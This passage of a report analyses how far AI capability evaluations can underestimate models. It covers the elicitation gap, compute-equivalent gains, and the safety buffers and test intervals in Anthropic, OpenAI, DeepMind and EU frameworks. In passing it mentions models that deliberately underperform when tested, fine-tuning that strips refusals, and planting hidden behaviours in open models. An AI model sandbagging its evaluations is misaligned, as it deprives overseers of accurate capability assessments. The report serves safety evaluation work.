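The same *k* converts a CEG into index points. On the scale of Ho and colleagues, a tenfold increase in compute adds 0.168 × ln 10, or 0.39 units. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 1.81 on that scale and GPT-5 is at 2.65. This difference of 0.84 units corresponds to 20 index points, so a tenfold increase in compute adds about 9 points. Estimates from individual LLaMA families range from 7 to 11 points. In a later table from Epoch AI, LLaMA-65B is almost 14 points above LLaMA-7B, which took about a thirteenth of the compute. That implies 12 points for a tenfold increase.

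To convert a CEG into months, divide its logarithm by the logarithm of the annual rate of progress *r*:

$$\text{months} = 12 \times \frac{\log \text{CEG}}{\log r}$$

The table uses 9.2 points per tenfold increase. It gives the months at two rates of software progress and at the rate the index's leading models have improved since September 2024, which is 14 points a year.

| CEG | Index points | Months at *r* = 6 | Months at *r* = 20 | Months of progress at the frontier |
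|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 11 | 6 | 6 |
| 10 | 9 | 15 | 9 | 8 |
| 30 | 14 | 23 | 14 | 12 |
| 100 | 18 | 31 | 18 | 16 |

The columns for *r* estimate how long better software would take to produce the gain with no increase in training compute. The last column also includes larger training runs. The two approaches are consistent at a rate of 6. Multiplying 6 by the four- to fivefold annual growth in pre-training compute gives 24 to 30 times a year, or about 13 index points.

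The result also depends on the period chosen. The leading non-reasoning models gained only 6 points a year, and at that rate a CEG of 10 equals 18 months of progress instead of 8. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration to April 2024, when the best score began rising 90 per cent faster.

### Estimates of software progress

The rate of 20 comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post by the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. For each of several capability levels, its author fitted a line through the models that had reached that level with less training compute than any earlier model. The compute needed fell by a factor of 16 a year on the median line and by about 60 on a weighted average. The factor for individual levels ranged from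 about 2 to 30,000. For the following year, MIRI expected a factor of about 20, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200.

Other estimates are lower. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) derives a rate of about 3.5 from METR's measurements of the length of tasks that models can complete, but it estimates the effect of compute from only two model families. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho gave a best guess of 10, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50.

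MIRI's figure is higher partly because it measures catching up, or how quickly developers can reach an existing level of capability with a smaller training run. They can do this by training on the outputs of the larger model that got there first. Readers of the post added that later models may be better tuned to the benchmarks or may have seen more of the questions. Reasoning models also use more inference compute, which the method does not count.

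### Why an old model gains less

All of these rates compare new models with old ones. They estimate how much less compute a developer would need to train a new model to the same level, and much of that saving doesn't apply to existing models.

Better pre-training data is one example. Ho argues that data probably accounts for more of the progress than new algorithms do. Developers used to train on largely unfiltered web pages, but now they clean the text heavily and add synthetic material aimed at the tasks they care about. A tester's model from 2024 cannot benefit from this data unless somebody retrains it on a large scale, which would exceed any reasonable limit for a post-training enhancement.

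Some of the measured progress also comes from methods that help more as training runs grow, like those in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. An existing model's size is fixed, so it doesn't get that extra benefit.

A tester needs the rate for post-training alone. According to Ho, developers publish too little about post-training compute for anyone to estimate that rate reliably. The main annual figure he knows of is a factor of 3 from Anthropic, which called it informal and gave no reasoning.

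Comparing successive releases on the ECI gives a rough check. DeepSeek built R1 from the same base model as V3. Judging by their names and sizes, the other pairs in the table probably share a base model too, except for GPT-4o and o1, whose link is Epoch AI's guess. The last column converts the change in ECI score to equivalent training compute, at 9.2 points per tenfold increase in compute.

| Earlier release | Later release | Months between | Change in points | Equivalent compute |
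|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | GPT-4o, November 2024 | 6 | 0.6 | 1.2 times |
| Llama 3.1-70B | Llama 3.3 70B | 4 | 2.0 | 1.6 times |
| Qwen3-235B, April 2025 | Qwen3-235B Thinking, July 2025 | 3 | 5.1 | 3.6 times |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | 1 | 6.6 | 5 times |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | o1 | 7 | 13.9 | 32 times |

The first two changes are well within the index's margin of error. The other three add or extend reasoning training, and the later models also write much longer answers, so the gains include the effect of extra inference compute. The figure of 32 for o1 is higher than Ho and Berg's central estimate of 10 for reasoning training, which suggests that the conversion is accurate only to within a factor of a few.

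These pairs suggest that an old model improves in jumps. GPT-4o barely changed over three releases, while the leading score on the index rose by about 8 points. But if o1 comes from GPT-4o, the base model kept pace with the frontier, because the frontier was advancing through post-training. An annual average would overstate the gains for a model that receives only routine updates and understate them in the months after someone finds a method as useful as reasoning training.

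### A gap between papers and the frontier

The index can also measure gaps that have little to do with elicitation. *Frontier Lag* compares the models tested in academic papers on language models with the highest-scoring model available at the time. In the September 2026 version, the median gap across 12,668 papers is 10.45 points. By the conversions above, that is about nine months of progress at the frontier, or a factor of 14 in training compute.

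Most papers don't give their test dates, so the audit estimated them. Among the 746 papers that do give a date and tested a model with an index score, the median gap is only 3.52 points, which is about three months, or a factor of 2.4. This smaller figure avoids errors in the estimated dates, but researchers who report their dates may also choose models more carefully.

*Frontier Lag* calls this a "publication elicitation gap", but it measures how far the models tested in published papers trail the frontier. A researcher who tested the best available model with a poor prompt, no tools and a tiny token budget would have a gap of zero, while one who got everything possible out of an older model could still have a large gap, because the gap is calculated from the model's index score and not from the researcher's results. The audit checks elicitation separately, by looking at what papers disclose.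 Only about a fifth of the full-text papers on reasoning models report whether reasoning was switched on.

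## Margins written into safety frameworks and regulation

A developer can allow for improvements made after a test by retesting at set intervals, by acting before the model reaches the dangerous level (a safety buffer), or both. Anthropic (2023) specified numerical values for the interval and the buffer in version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 19 September 2023. It dropped the buffer a year later and the compute interval by 2026. European Union rules also require a safety margin but let the developer choose its size.

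### The numbers in Anthropic's first policy

Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels and placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at level 2. A model would be at level 3 if access to it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it showed early signs of being able to replicate itself without human help. Anthropic committed to pause training before a model became too capable for the security measures in place.

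Testers were to look for signs of level 3 after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even during a training run, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. Anthropic designed the tests to trigger below the level it was worried about and aimed for a sixfold safety buffer.

The definition of level 3 allowed for part of the elicitation gap. A model qualified if it already had the dangerous capability or could gain it through post-training costing less than 1 per cent of its total training cost. Testers had to use the best techniques they knew of, including fine-tuning, scaffolds, tools and prompts. Anthropic noted that fine-tuning on this budget could almost certainly remove a model's trained refusals, so refusals alone would not keep a model out of level 3.

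For self-replication, Anthropic listed five sample tasks that would each take a human expert about two to eight hours, such as adding a feature to a software package or planting a hidden behaviour in an open model. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and it met the threshold if it passed at least half the tasks. Each try could use about $1,000 of inference, roughly the cost of an expert for eight hours, and testers were to raise this budget to allow for known improvements they had not yet built.

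### How an interval, a buffer and a low pass mark differ

The interval limits how much a model can grow between tests. The buffer is the distance between the result that triggers action and the capability that Anthropic considered dangerous. Anthropic explained the sixfold buffer only by saying that it was larger than the fourfold interval, so that training could continue safely while testers worked.

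Suppose the tests trigger at 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP of effective compute, which puts the dangerous level at 6 × 10<sup>25</sup>. A model tested just below 10<sup>25</sup> triggers nothing, and its next test comes at just under 4 × 10<sup>25</sup>. By then it is only a factor of 1.5 from the dangerous level:

$$\frac{6}{4} = 1.5$$

The remaining margin has to cover training during the tests, weaknesses in the testers' elicitation and enhancements discovered later. If a model is tested exactly at the trigger, the whole factor of six remains. Testing at every doubling would leave at least a factor of three.

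With a low pass mark, a model can pass even if its performance is unreliable. Anthropic expected that someone could easily improve a model that succeeds 10 per cent of the time. This is plausible when attempts take few resources and are easy to check, but less plausible when only one attempt is possible.

"Once in ten tries" is also a slightly different rule from "10 per cent of the time". In ten independent tries, a model with a true success rate of 10 per cent has a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, and a model with a rate of 5 per cent has a 40 per cent chance. With five tasks, a model needs to pass three to meet the threshold, so one with a 10 per cent success rate on each task would meet it about 77 per cent of the time.

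The low pass mark makes no difference when the model fails every attempt at a task, even if a software bug is the only cause. Anthropic therefore wanted a person to read the records of failed attempts and look for faults in the elicitation.

Anthropic said it set the threshold at half the tasks to implement the buffer, but it did not explain why a model that passes half the tasks should be a factor of six below the dangerous level. It would have needed a baseline curve for these tasks to establish that.

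Effective compute was also hard to apply to post-training. Anthropic defined it as roughly the compute a model would have needed without improvements in pre-training or fine-tuning techniques. By that definition, an enhancement with a CEG of 10 should by itself prompt a new test. But the suggested measures of effective compute, such as the model's error in predicting text, would probably barely change with a better scaffold or a longer reasoning budget, so those gains would have been missed until the next three-monthly test.

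Under the policy, if Anthropic discovered that it had missed a gap and a deployed model could pass the tests, it would stop offering the model to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks. It expected that the buffer would usually make withdrawing the model unnecessary. If a test triggered but Anthropic found that the buffer was larger than sixfold and the model was not close to level 3, it could write new tests and continue training.

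Anthropic expected that higher safety levels might need tests at every doubling of effective compute, or a larger buffer to allow for the pace of progress in post-training and elicitation. It also acknowledged that future post-training improvements were hard to estimate, and that they might let a stolen level 3 model survive and spread.

### Early intervals at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Other developers chose different testing intervals. In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, OpenAI planned to test whenever effective compute had more than doubled or a major algorithmic breakthrough had occurred. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024, aimed for tests at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. It also promised early-warning tests with an adequate safety buffer but did not specify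 the buffer's size. If the buffer were sixfold, like Anthropic's, no margin might remain by the time of the next test.

The intervals are easier to compare in months. In a later version of its policy, Anthropic illustrates a year of ordinary progress with three times the compute and algorithms three times as efficient, which together multiply effective compute by nine. At that rate, effective compute doubles in just under four months, quadruples in just under eight and grows sixfold in about ten. A developer testing every three months would have run a test before reaching any of the compute intervals, so the compute rules would have mattered mainly when a developer scaled up unusually fast.

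### How Anthropic dropped its numbers

Version 2.0 of the policy, from October 2024, kept the fourfold interval but extended the time limit from three months to six months of accumulated post-training enhancements. Anthropic had found that testing every three months made its teams prioritise frequent tests over thorough tests and better methods. This trade-off affects the elicitation gap, because a hurried test with poor elicitation may reveal less than a careful test three months later.

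The same version removed both the 1 per cent rule and the buffer of six. Anthropic explains in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that new research can make specific methods outdated, and that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to predict the precise buffer confidently. Testers instead had to match the effort expected of potential adversaries and estimate informally how further scaling and research would affect the results. Anthropic also stopped relying on tests specified in advance. It required an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each dangerous capability, but gave no figure for "far enough".

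The new requirement to match adversaries addresses the elicitation gap better than the old rule, which set a fixed 1 per cent of training cost. One per cent of a very large training run may be more than a criminal group could spend, while a state that had stolen the weights could spend much more. The new requirement is harder for outsiders to verify, because they would have to know what Anthropic expects an adversary to do, whereas anyone with access to Anthropic's accounts could in principle have checked the 1 per cent rule.

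Anthropic completely rewrote its policy in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. As of version 3.4 (8 July 2026), the policy had no compute interval, no numerical buffer and no rule for how much effort testers must put into elicitation. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on the risks of its models and the evidence for its conclusions. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, and within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

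A schedule in months permits larger jumps in effective compute when progress speeds up. In Anthropic's example of ordinary progress, effective compute grows threefold in six months. If the pace doubled, so that developers made two years of ordinary progress in one, it would grow ninefold in the same period. An interval defined by a fourfold increase in effective compute would have shortened automatically. The separate analyses can fill some of this gap, but they depend on Anthropic's judgement of what counts as significantly more capable.

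Crossing a threshold also has different consequences now. Anthropic promises to delay development or deployment where necessary if it has a significant lead in developing highly capable models, or if all relevant competitors have strong safety measures. In other cases it would consider pausing but does not promise to. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

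### A threshold met in advance

Anthropic's policy still uses effective compute to define one of its danger thresholds, which concerns AI that automates research. Among other conditions, a model meets the threshold if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double the baseline rate and the increase plausibly comes largely from automation. In the example above, doubling the rate means an 81-fold increase in effective compute in a year instead of a ninefold one. These figures describe how quickly new models improve, not how much better a finished model could perform.

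Anthropic and METR, an outside reviewer, have reached different conclusions about when a model crossed this kind of threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models the company had in mid-July were low. But METR, which had access to a private version of the report and other internal data, thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

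Five days later, Anthropic announced in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that the decision reflected its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not what it had observed in current models. The day before the announcement, Anthropic had said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, though with uncertainty, that this model did not meet the threshold.

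Basing decisions on expected future models works somewhat like a safety margin, because it can prompt protective measures before the dangerous model exists. But the size of that margin depends on a forecast, which outsiders cannot compare with a published figure as they could with a sixfold buffer.

### What EU rules require

The EU's AI Act places legal obligations on providers of general-purpose AI models that pose systemic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) explains that a provider can demonstrate compliance by signing the Act's Code of Practice, which requires it to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets certain criteria.

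The safety and security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, requires signatories to use state-of-the-art elicitation, for example by fine-tuning the model or adjusting its inference compute, scaffolds and tools. For misuse risks, the elicitation must at least match what likely misusers could realistically do. It must also match the model's expected use, with equivalent scaffolds and tools.

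Signatories must also set an acceptable level of risk, with a safety margin. The margin must allow for possible capability improvements after the assessment and for under-elicitation during it, which are the two meanings of "elicitation gap". The Code gives no number for either.

Signatories re-test models with lighter tests at trigger points they define themselves. These can be based on time, training compute or inference compute, among other things. Signatories must also update their report on a model if they have reason to believe its conclusions no longer hold. For their most capable models, they must generally give the AI Office an updated report at least every six months.

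As a rule of thumb, the European Commission's guidelines, also from July 2025, treat a company that modifies somebody else's model as the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For a model trained with 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, the limit is about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

Nearly all of these enhancements fall below that limit, even the reasoning training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, at an estimated 20 per cent. A company could therefore make a published model much more capable without becoming responsible for it as the provider of a new model. The limit is based on the compute a modification uses, whereas the elicitation gap depends on how much capability it adds. As developers move more of their compute to post-training, more modifications may reach the limit, but modifications that rely on extra inference will not.

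The original provider's duties cover some of these cases, since its safety margin has to allow for later improvements. For a model with published weights, the provider would have to forecast what third parties might do to the model using up to a third of the original training compute.

### An assessment of twelve frameworks

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored the safety frameworks of twelve developers against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent.

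The criteria reflect the view that thresholds should include safety margins, because dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly. Stelling and colleagues also note that developers may need to update their safeguards when scaffolds improve, even if the model has not changed.

A margin has to be measured from a defined limit, but every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Setting such limits falls under risk analysis and evaluation, where the median score was 17 per cent and the combined best practice scored 39 per cent, the lowest of the four categories. Comparing test results with thresholds falls under risk treatment, where the figures were 21 and 54 per cent.

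These category scores are only indirect evidence about elicitation, because each combines many criteria. Some developers do refer to likely misusers in their frameworks. Anthropic did so in 2024, and in its April 2025 framework OpenAI said that its tests should approximate what the adversary in its threat model could extract, using the best available scaffolds and a version of the model that rarely refuses. Both companies were describing an aim, and to justify a particular test result, a developer would also have to explain how much money, skill and time it assumed the adversary had, and how its own testers compared.

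The assessment covers published commitments rather than practice, so a developer with a vague framework may still test its models carefully. The scoring also involved subjective judgement. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clear justification, and that outsiders struggle to distinguish this from reasonable adaptation when a company publishes no changelog. Anthropic does publish one, so outsiders can examine and criticise its reasons for dropping the buffer.

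Legal enforcement may make these documents less precise. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and sets fines of up to $1 million for violating it, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. This gives companies a reason to avoid numbers, because a developer that promises a sixfold buffer is easier to hold to account than one that promises an adequate buffer. Anthropic says it handles such legal requirements in separate documents.

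### Where the numbers came from

The table lists the numerical rules and the reasons their authors gave for them.

| Rule | Figure | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's interval, 2023 | 2 times effective compute | To catch notable changes in capability |
| Anthropic's intervals, 2023 | 4 times effective compute; 3 months | To limit overshoot and monitor post-training |
| Anthropic's buffer, 2023 | 6 times effective compute | Larger than the interval |
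| Anthropic's elicitation budget, 2023 | Under 1% of training cost | None |
| Anthropic's pass mark, 2023 | 1 success in 10 tries, on half the tasks | A 10% success rate is probably easy to raise; half the tasks was a cautious choice |
| Google DeepMind's intervals, 2024 | 6 times effective compute; 3 months | None |
| Anthropic's intervals, 2024 | 4 times effective compute; 6 months | Testing more often left less time for thorough tests |
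| EU limit for modified models, 2025 | One third of original training compute | A modification that large is likely to change the model significantly |

None of these rules cites a published estimate of the elicitation gap. The pass mark comes closest, because it depends on a claim about how far elicitation can raise a success rate, but Anthropic gave no data for that claim. Anthropic could not have based the buffer of six on the survey by Davidson and colleagues, which appeared three months after the policy. The survey's estimates were available when Anthropic revised the policy in October 2024, and many were larger than six.

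## How large a discount the estimates support

The published estimates support a safety margin of roughly 6 to 20 times the training compute for a hosted model, if competent testers gave it a generous inference budget and will test it again within six months. If the inference budget was small, the same calculation can give a margin of 80 times or more, and repeating the test with more tokens is better than using a larger margin. All these figures depend on assumptions that nobody has checked by experiment.

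### The parts of a margin

A margin has to cover the elicitation that testers missed, the methods that people will add before the next test, and the extra inference that a user can afford. If these were independent, they would multiply:

$$M = E \times 10^{\,gt} \times B^{1/r}$$

*M* is the margin and *E* is the factor for missed elicitation. New methods add *g* orders of magnitude a year for the *t* years until the next test. *B* is the user's inference budget divided by the tester's, and *r* is the number of orders of magnitude of inference that replace one order of magnitude of training compute.

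| Part | Assumption | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Missed elicitation | Competent testers left about half an order of magnitude | 3 |
| New methods | 0.6 to 1.6 orders a year, for six months | 2 to 6.3 |
| More inference | 100 times the tester's budget, at 1.4 orders per order | 27 |
| Product | All three are independent | 160 to 510 |

The factor of 3 is a guess, but it is compatible with METR's results. METR gained 8 points by improving its GPT-4 agents, which is equivalent to about a factor of 2 in training compute. If the errors on the before and after scores are independent, the true gain could be between 0 and about 16 points, or a factor of 1 to 5. A tester with a broken scaffold could underestimate a model's capabilities by far more.

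The range for new methods comes from the March 2024 estimate by Lifland and colleagues. It reflects only their uncertainty about how well enhancements combine, not the errors in the individual gains. The estimate also spreads progress evenly over time, although existing models tend to improve in jumps.

Many users could afford 100 times the inference a tester uses, since a run that costs the tester $10 in tokens would cost them $1,000. The equivalent increase in training compute is much less certain. Ruiloba Portilla reports a rate of 1.4 orders of magnitude of inference per order of magnitude of training compute, which makes the increase 27-fold, but his token counts imply a rate of 1.16, which makes it 53-fold. For a single model whose own budget grows, the older rule of thumb puts the rate at 1.5 to 2.5, which makes the increase only 6-fold to 22-fold.

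The factor can vary widely, as data that Lifland and colleagues collected on HumanEval show. OpenAI's code-davinci-002, a coding model from 2022, solved 47 per cent of the problems with one attempt and 92 per cent within 100 attempts. On their fitted curve, that rise is equivalent to increasing training compute by a factor of about 160, assuming that somebody can recognise the correct program. With CodeT, in which the model writes its own tests and uses them to choose among its programs, roughly the same amount of inference gave 66 per cent, equivalent to a factor of about 5. GPT-4 started at about 79 per cent and reached 84 per cent with 128 attempts, equivalent to a factor of 2, although the two scores come from different papers.

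### Counting the same inference twice

CodeT also shows that the product of 160 to 510 is too high, because it counts the gain from some inference twice. Lifland and colleagues list CodeT among the new scaffolds that made up the growth in gains, but CodeT works by using about 100 times as much inference. The product therefore includes the gain from that inference once under new methods and again in the factor for 100 times the inference.

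The calculation depends on how much inference the testers used. If they gave the model as much as a well-funded user would, *B* is 1 and the factor for inference disappears. If they used a hundredth of that, the factor stays, but the new methods should count only for what they add without extra inference. Nobody has measured that share, so the middle rows below use two assumed values.

| Case | Missed elicitation | New methods | More inference | Margin |
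|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything multiplied | 3 | 2 to 6.3 | 27 | 160 to 510 |
| Small test budget; half of the methods' growth was extra inference | 3 | 1.4 to 2.5 | 27 | 110 to 200 |
| Small test budget; all of the growth was extra inference | 3 | 1 | 27 | 80 |
| Test budget as large as the user's | 3 | 2 to 6.3 | 1 | 6 to 19 |

"Half" here means half of the orders of magnitude. With the lower inference factor of 6 to 22, the third row would be about 19 to 65. The last row may still be slightly too high, because some of the growth in it came from larger inference budgets. Missed elicitation can also overlap with inference, since tests commonly go wrong when an agent stops with most of its tokens unused.

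Training that improves a model's results at a small inference budget can worsen them at a larger one. *Budget Internalization* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on small models with a fixed limit on answer length. Training Qwen3.5-4B with a limit of about 4,000 tokens raised its accuracy by 34.8 points at that budget, but at 64,000 tokens the trained model scored 30.2 points below the original. With 64,000 tokens available on competition maths problems, the original wrote about 27,000 on average and the trained model only about 5,000.

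The same reversal appeared in all 18 training runs, on models from three families. With a longer budget, the trained model did worse than the untrained one, although multiplying the gain from training by the gain from a longer budget would have predicted the best result for that combination. Developers who want long reasoning train with much higher limits, as DeepSeek did, so the effect may be small in leading models. The reversal is still a reason to measure combined enhancements directly.

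### Turning the margin into a test score

Testers see scores, so a margin in training compute is useful only if they can convert it into a score that triggers protective measures. On a straight baseline that rises by *s* points for each tenfold increase in compute, the trigger is

$$p_{\text{trigger}} = p_{\text{danger}} - s\,\log_{10} M$$

Suppose a developer considers a model dangerous when it scores 60 per cent. If the baseline score rises by 10 points per order of magnitude of training compute, a 20-fold compute margin lowers the trigger by 13 points, to 47 per cent. If it rises by 40 points, the same margin lowers the trigger by 52 points, to 8 per cent. The test would then be almost useless as a warning, because a score of 8 per cent on 100 questions has a standard error of nearly 3 points, and a model could exceed it by guessing if the questions were multiple-choice.

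Real baselines are curved, and the S-shaped one that Lifland and colleagues fitted to HumanEval gives more moderate results. On that curve, the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) fall by a factor of roughly the square root of the margin. The last column below assumes a danger level of 80 per cent.

| Margin | Reduction at 10 points per order | Reduction at 40 points per order | Trigger on the HumanEval curve |
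|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8 points | 31 points | 62% |
| 20 | 13 points | 52 points | 47% |
| 160 | 22 points | 88 points | 24% |
| 510 | 27 points | 108 points | 15% |

Davidson and colleagues suggest creating a buffer by lowering either the success rate that counts as a pass or the number of tasks a model must pass. Either change is equivalent to a margin in compute, whose size depends on the baseline. Lowering a pass mark from 50 to 10 per cent gives a margin of a factor of nearly 80 on the HumanEval curve, but a factor of 10 on a straight line that rises 40 points per order of magnitude of compute.

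A steep baseline is a problem only if the test is too hard for models near the trigger. Testers can add easier tasks or give credit for partial progress. The Last Ones, the simulated attack that AISI uses, gives credit for each of its 32 steps, so a model far from completing the attack still gets a score that testers can track.

For the inference part of the margin, testers can often skip the conversion to training compute. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* reports that a budget 78 times the usual one raised scores on Humanity's Last Exam by about 12 points on average. That gain is equivalent to a factor of 15 in training compute if the baseline rises by 10 points with each tenfold increase in training compute, and a factor of 2 if it rises by 40. Nobody outside the companies can tell which is closer. A tester who used the usual budget could instead lower the trigger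 by 12 points, though the gain varied so much between models that the right adjustment for any one of them might be near zero or above 20.

### Whether later gains have a ceiling

A score plus a margin is an upper bound only if later gains stop somewhere or the margin only has to hold for a limited time. In 2023, Davidson and colleagues listed whether gains have a ceiling as an open question. They suspected that some techniques were one-time gains. Majority voting, for example, is such an obvious way to choose among answers that a much better one may not exist. They saw more room for improvement in tools, fine-tuning data and scaffolds. The limit of 10,000 that Lifland and colleagues proposed for GPT-2 at competitive programming is too high to help set a margin.

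Some newer evidence suggests limits on what inference compute can add. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) tested ten leading models on a broad set of agent tasks. Longer runs eventually stopped helping. When the models made separate attempts, they often produced a correct answer but frequently failed to choose it. The study left out methods that compress old text, though. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* used one, and its curves for command-line work and short hacking exercises never levelled off. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different tasks, but a limit found with one way of using tokens may disappear with another.

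A curve can also level off either because the model can get no further or because little of the task is left. On The Last Ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5 apparently levelled off because it could get no further, while Claude Mythos Preview levelled off after completing most of the steps, so only Sonnet 4.5's result is reassuring about the model's capability.

The historical record is unlikely to show how large the gains can get, because researchers rarely spend years improving one model. A better model usually arrives within months, and they move on to it. The gains found for an old model are therefore weak evidence of what a large team could get from it if no new models were available.

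For a hosted model, the developer can manage without a ceiling because the margin only has to last until the next test, provided the developer is able and willing to restrict the model if the result is bad. None of these multiples covers a model that deliberately underperforms when tested.

### From benchmarks to dangerous tasks

Most of the estimates concern maths, coding and general knowledge, and the gains on dangerous tasks could be larger or smaller. METR suggests they may be larger because developers have already optimised their models for common uses, which may leave more easy improvements for capabilities that few customers want. METR did not design its own 195 tasks specifically to test dangerous capabilities.

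The gain from inference probably depends on how well the model can check its work. AISI reports that gains appear strongest where agents can test their results and recover from mistakes, as in coding and hacking. It suggests they may be weaker where feedback is missing, delayed or noisy. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget added 15.5 points when the model was told whether each answer was right and 8.3 points when it was not. On the medical test HealthBench, the larger budget added almost nothing.

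An inference factor of 27 could therefore be much too small for hacking and much too large for medical advice. For advice on laboratory work, where an experiment may take days to fail, the factor could be close to 1 for the model alone, but it might be higher if a group runs the experiments and returns the results to the model. A developer that uses the same margin for every danger would probably be too cautious about some and not cautious enough about others.

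A discount can't correct for a test that cut the model off too early, because lowering the trigger doesn't help when capable and incapable models get the same score. The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours, and according to AISI, no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. A test that allowed only 10 million tokens and counted only completed attacks would have scored every model at zero, including those that could finish with a larger limit.

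### Margins of hundreds and margins of a few times

On the Epoch Capabilities Index, a tenfold increase in training compute adds about 9 points, so a 160- to 510-fold margin is 20 to 25 points, or 17 to 21 months of progress at the frontier. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the dangerous level were GPT-6 Astra's score of 166. The trigger would be between 141 and 146, and GPT-5, released 13 months before Astra, would already exceed it with a score of 150.

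If developers thought that danger was less than a year and a half away, such a margin would flag nearly every leading model. A developer who considers those alarms correct can adopt the protective measures immediately, since a test that every new model triggers does not help decide which ones need them. With a margin of 20, the trigger in the same example would be about 154, roughly 10 months before the dangerous level. That leaves time to act and still distinguishes GPT-5 from Astra.

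Margins of a few times can be too small. Anthropic's original buffer was sixfold, but reasoning training was equivalent to about a tenfold increase in training compute on maths and science tests. A model tested just below the trigger in early 2024 could therefore have passed the dangerous level by the end of the year. If the testers had also missed a threefold gain, the combined thirtyfold gain would have exceeded even a twentyfold margin.

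This objection is weaker for a hosted model. In 2024, only OpenAI could give GPT-4o that kind of training, and it could test the result before releasing it. The developer needs to treat such a large improvement as a new model and test it again, even if no test is scheduled. The margin then only has to cover improvements that customers can make, such as prompts, scaffolds and any fine-tuning the company sells. If outsiders have the weights, they can do the larger training themselves without the developer testing the result, so the margin has to cover that too.

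### Retesting, monitoring and direct forecasts

More frequent tests reduce only the part of the margin that covers new methods. Testing every three months instead of six lowers that factor from 2–6.3 to 1.4–2.5, and lowers the total for a test with a generous inference budget from 6–19 to 4–8. But if the shorter schedule made testers hurry, and this raised the factor for missed elicitation from 3 to 5, the total would be 7–13. That is larger than with six-month testing at the slow rate of progress (7 versus 6) and smaller at the fast rate (13 versus 19).

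Under one developer's framework, quoted by Stelling and colleagues, the company may test more often or move its alert threshold if the rate of progress suggests that its safety buffer is no longer adequate. This is sensible because the growth rate is among the least certain inputs. Outsiders cannot judge whether the company follows this rule unless it publishes the rate it assumed. Stelling and colleagues scored the framework 25 per cent on its treatment of post-training enhancements and asked for the forecasts behind the buffer. They also noted that reasoning models make the problem harder, since people can often improve them just by using more inference.

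A provider that hosts its model can also watch for improvements as they happen. According to Davidson and colleagues, developers who monitor how customers use a model may need a smaller buffer and less exhaustive testing. They could analyse inputs and outputs, remove risky features or limit how often a customer can call the model. Limits on use also cap *B*, although a determined group could spread its work over many accounts. Monitoring works less well if each request looks harmless by itself, or if a single success can cause serious harm before anyone reacts.

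Testing at several inference budgets lets testers measure the most uncertain factor in the margin instead of estimating it. In an example from AISI's hacking tests, a model's success rate rises from 5 per cent with 2 million tokens to 30 per cent with 50 million, or by 12.5 points for every fivefold increase. A tester who had stopped at 10 million tokens would have seen the rate rise from 5 to 17.5 per cent, and could have predicted the result at 50 million by extending the trend in a straight line. The same line gives about 42 per cent at 250 million, but this is less certain because the success rate must level off eventually.

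AISI describes forecasting the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones as an open question. It is working on methods for this, and on finding the smallest budget above which a model doesn't complete any harder tasks. Plotting scores over several budgets also helps distinguish between kinds of attacker, since the scores at high budgets are relevant to a state and those at low budgets to a person with a few hundred dollars.

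The fixed-model experiments that Lifland and colleagues recommend could be used to forecast the dangerous capability itself. Testing every combination of five enhancements, each either on or off, takes 32 runs of a benchmark. Repeating these tests every few months with the same weights and any new methods would show how fast an existing model improves at that capability, which no published estimate does. Lifland and colleagues say much of the code is freely available, but they expect practical difficulties.

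This approach doesn't use a baseline curve, so it avoids the question of what more training compute would have achieved. It requires a good test of the capability and enough time to see a trend. It can also miss a sudden improvement, as the forecast for simple software agents did when reasoning models appeared. Testers still need to allow for unknown methods, because no experiment on today's techniques can measure their effect. The case for a numerical discount is strongest for this part of the margin. Testers can measure much of the rest by using better scaffolds and larger budgets.

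### Open and stolen weights

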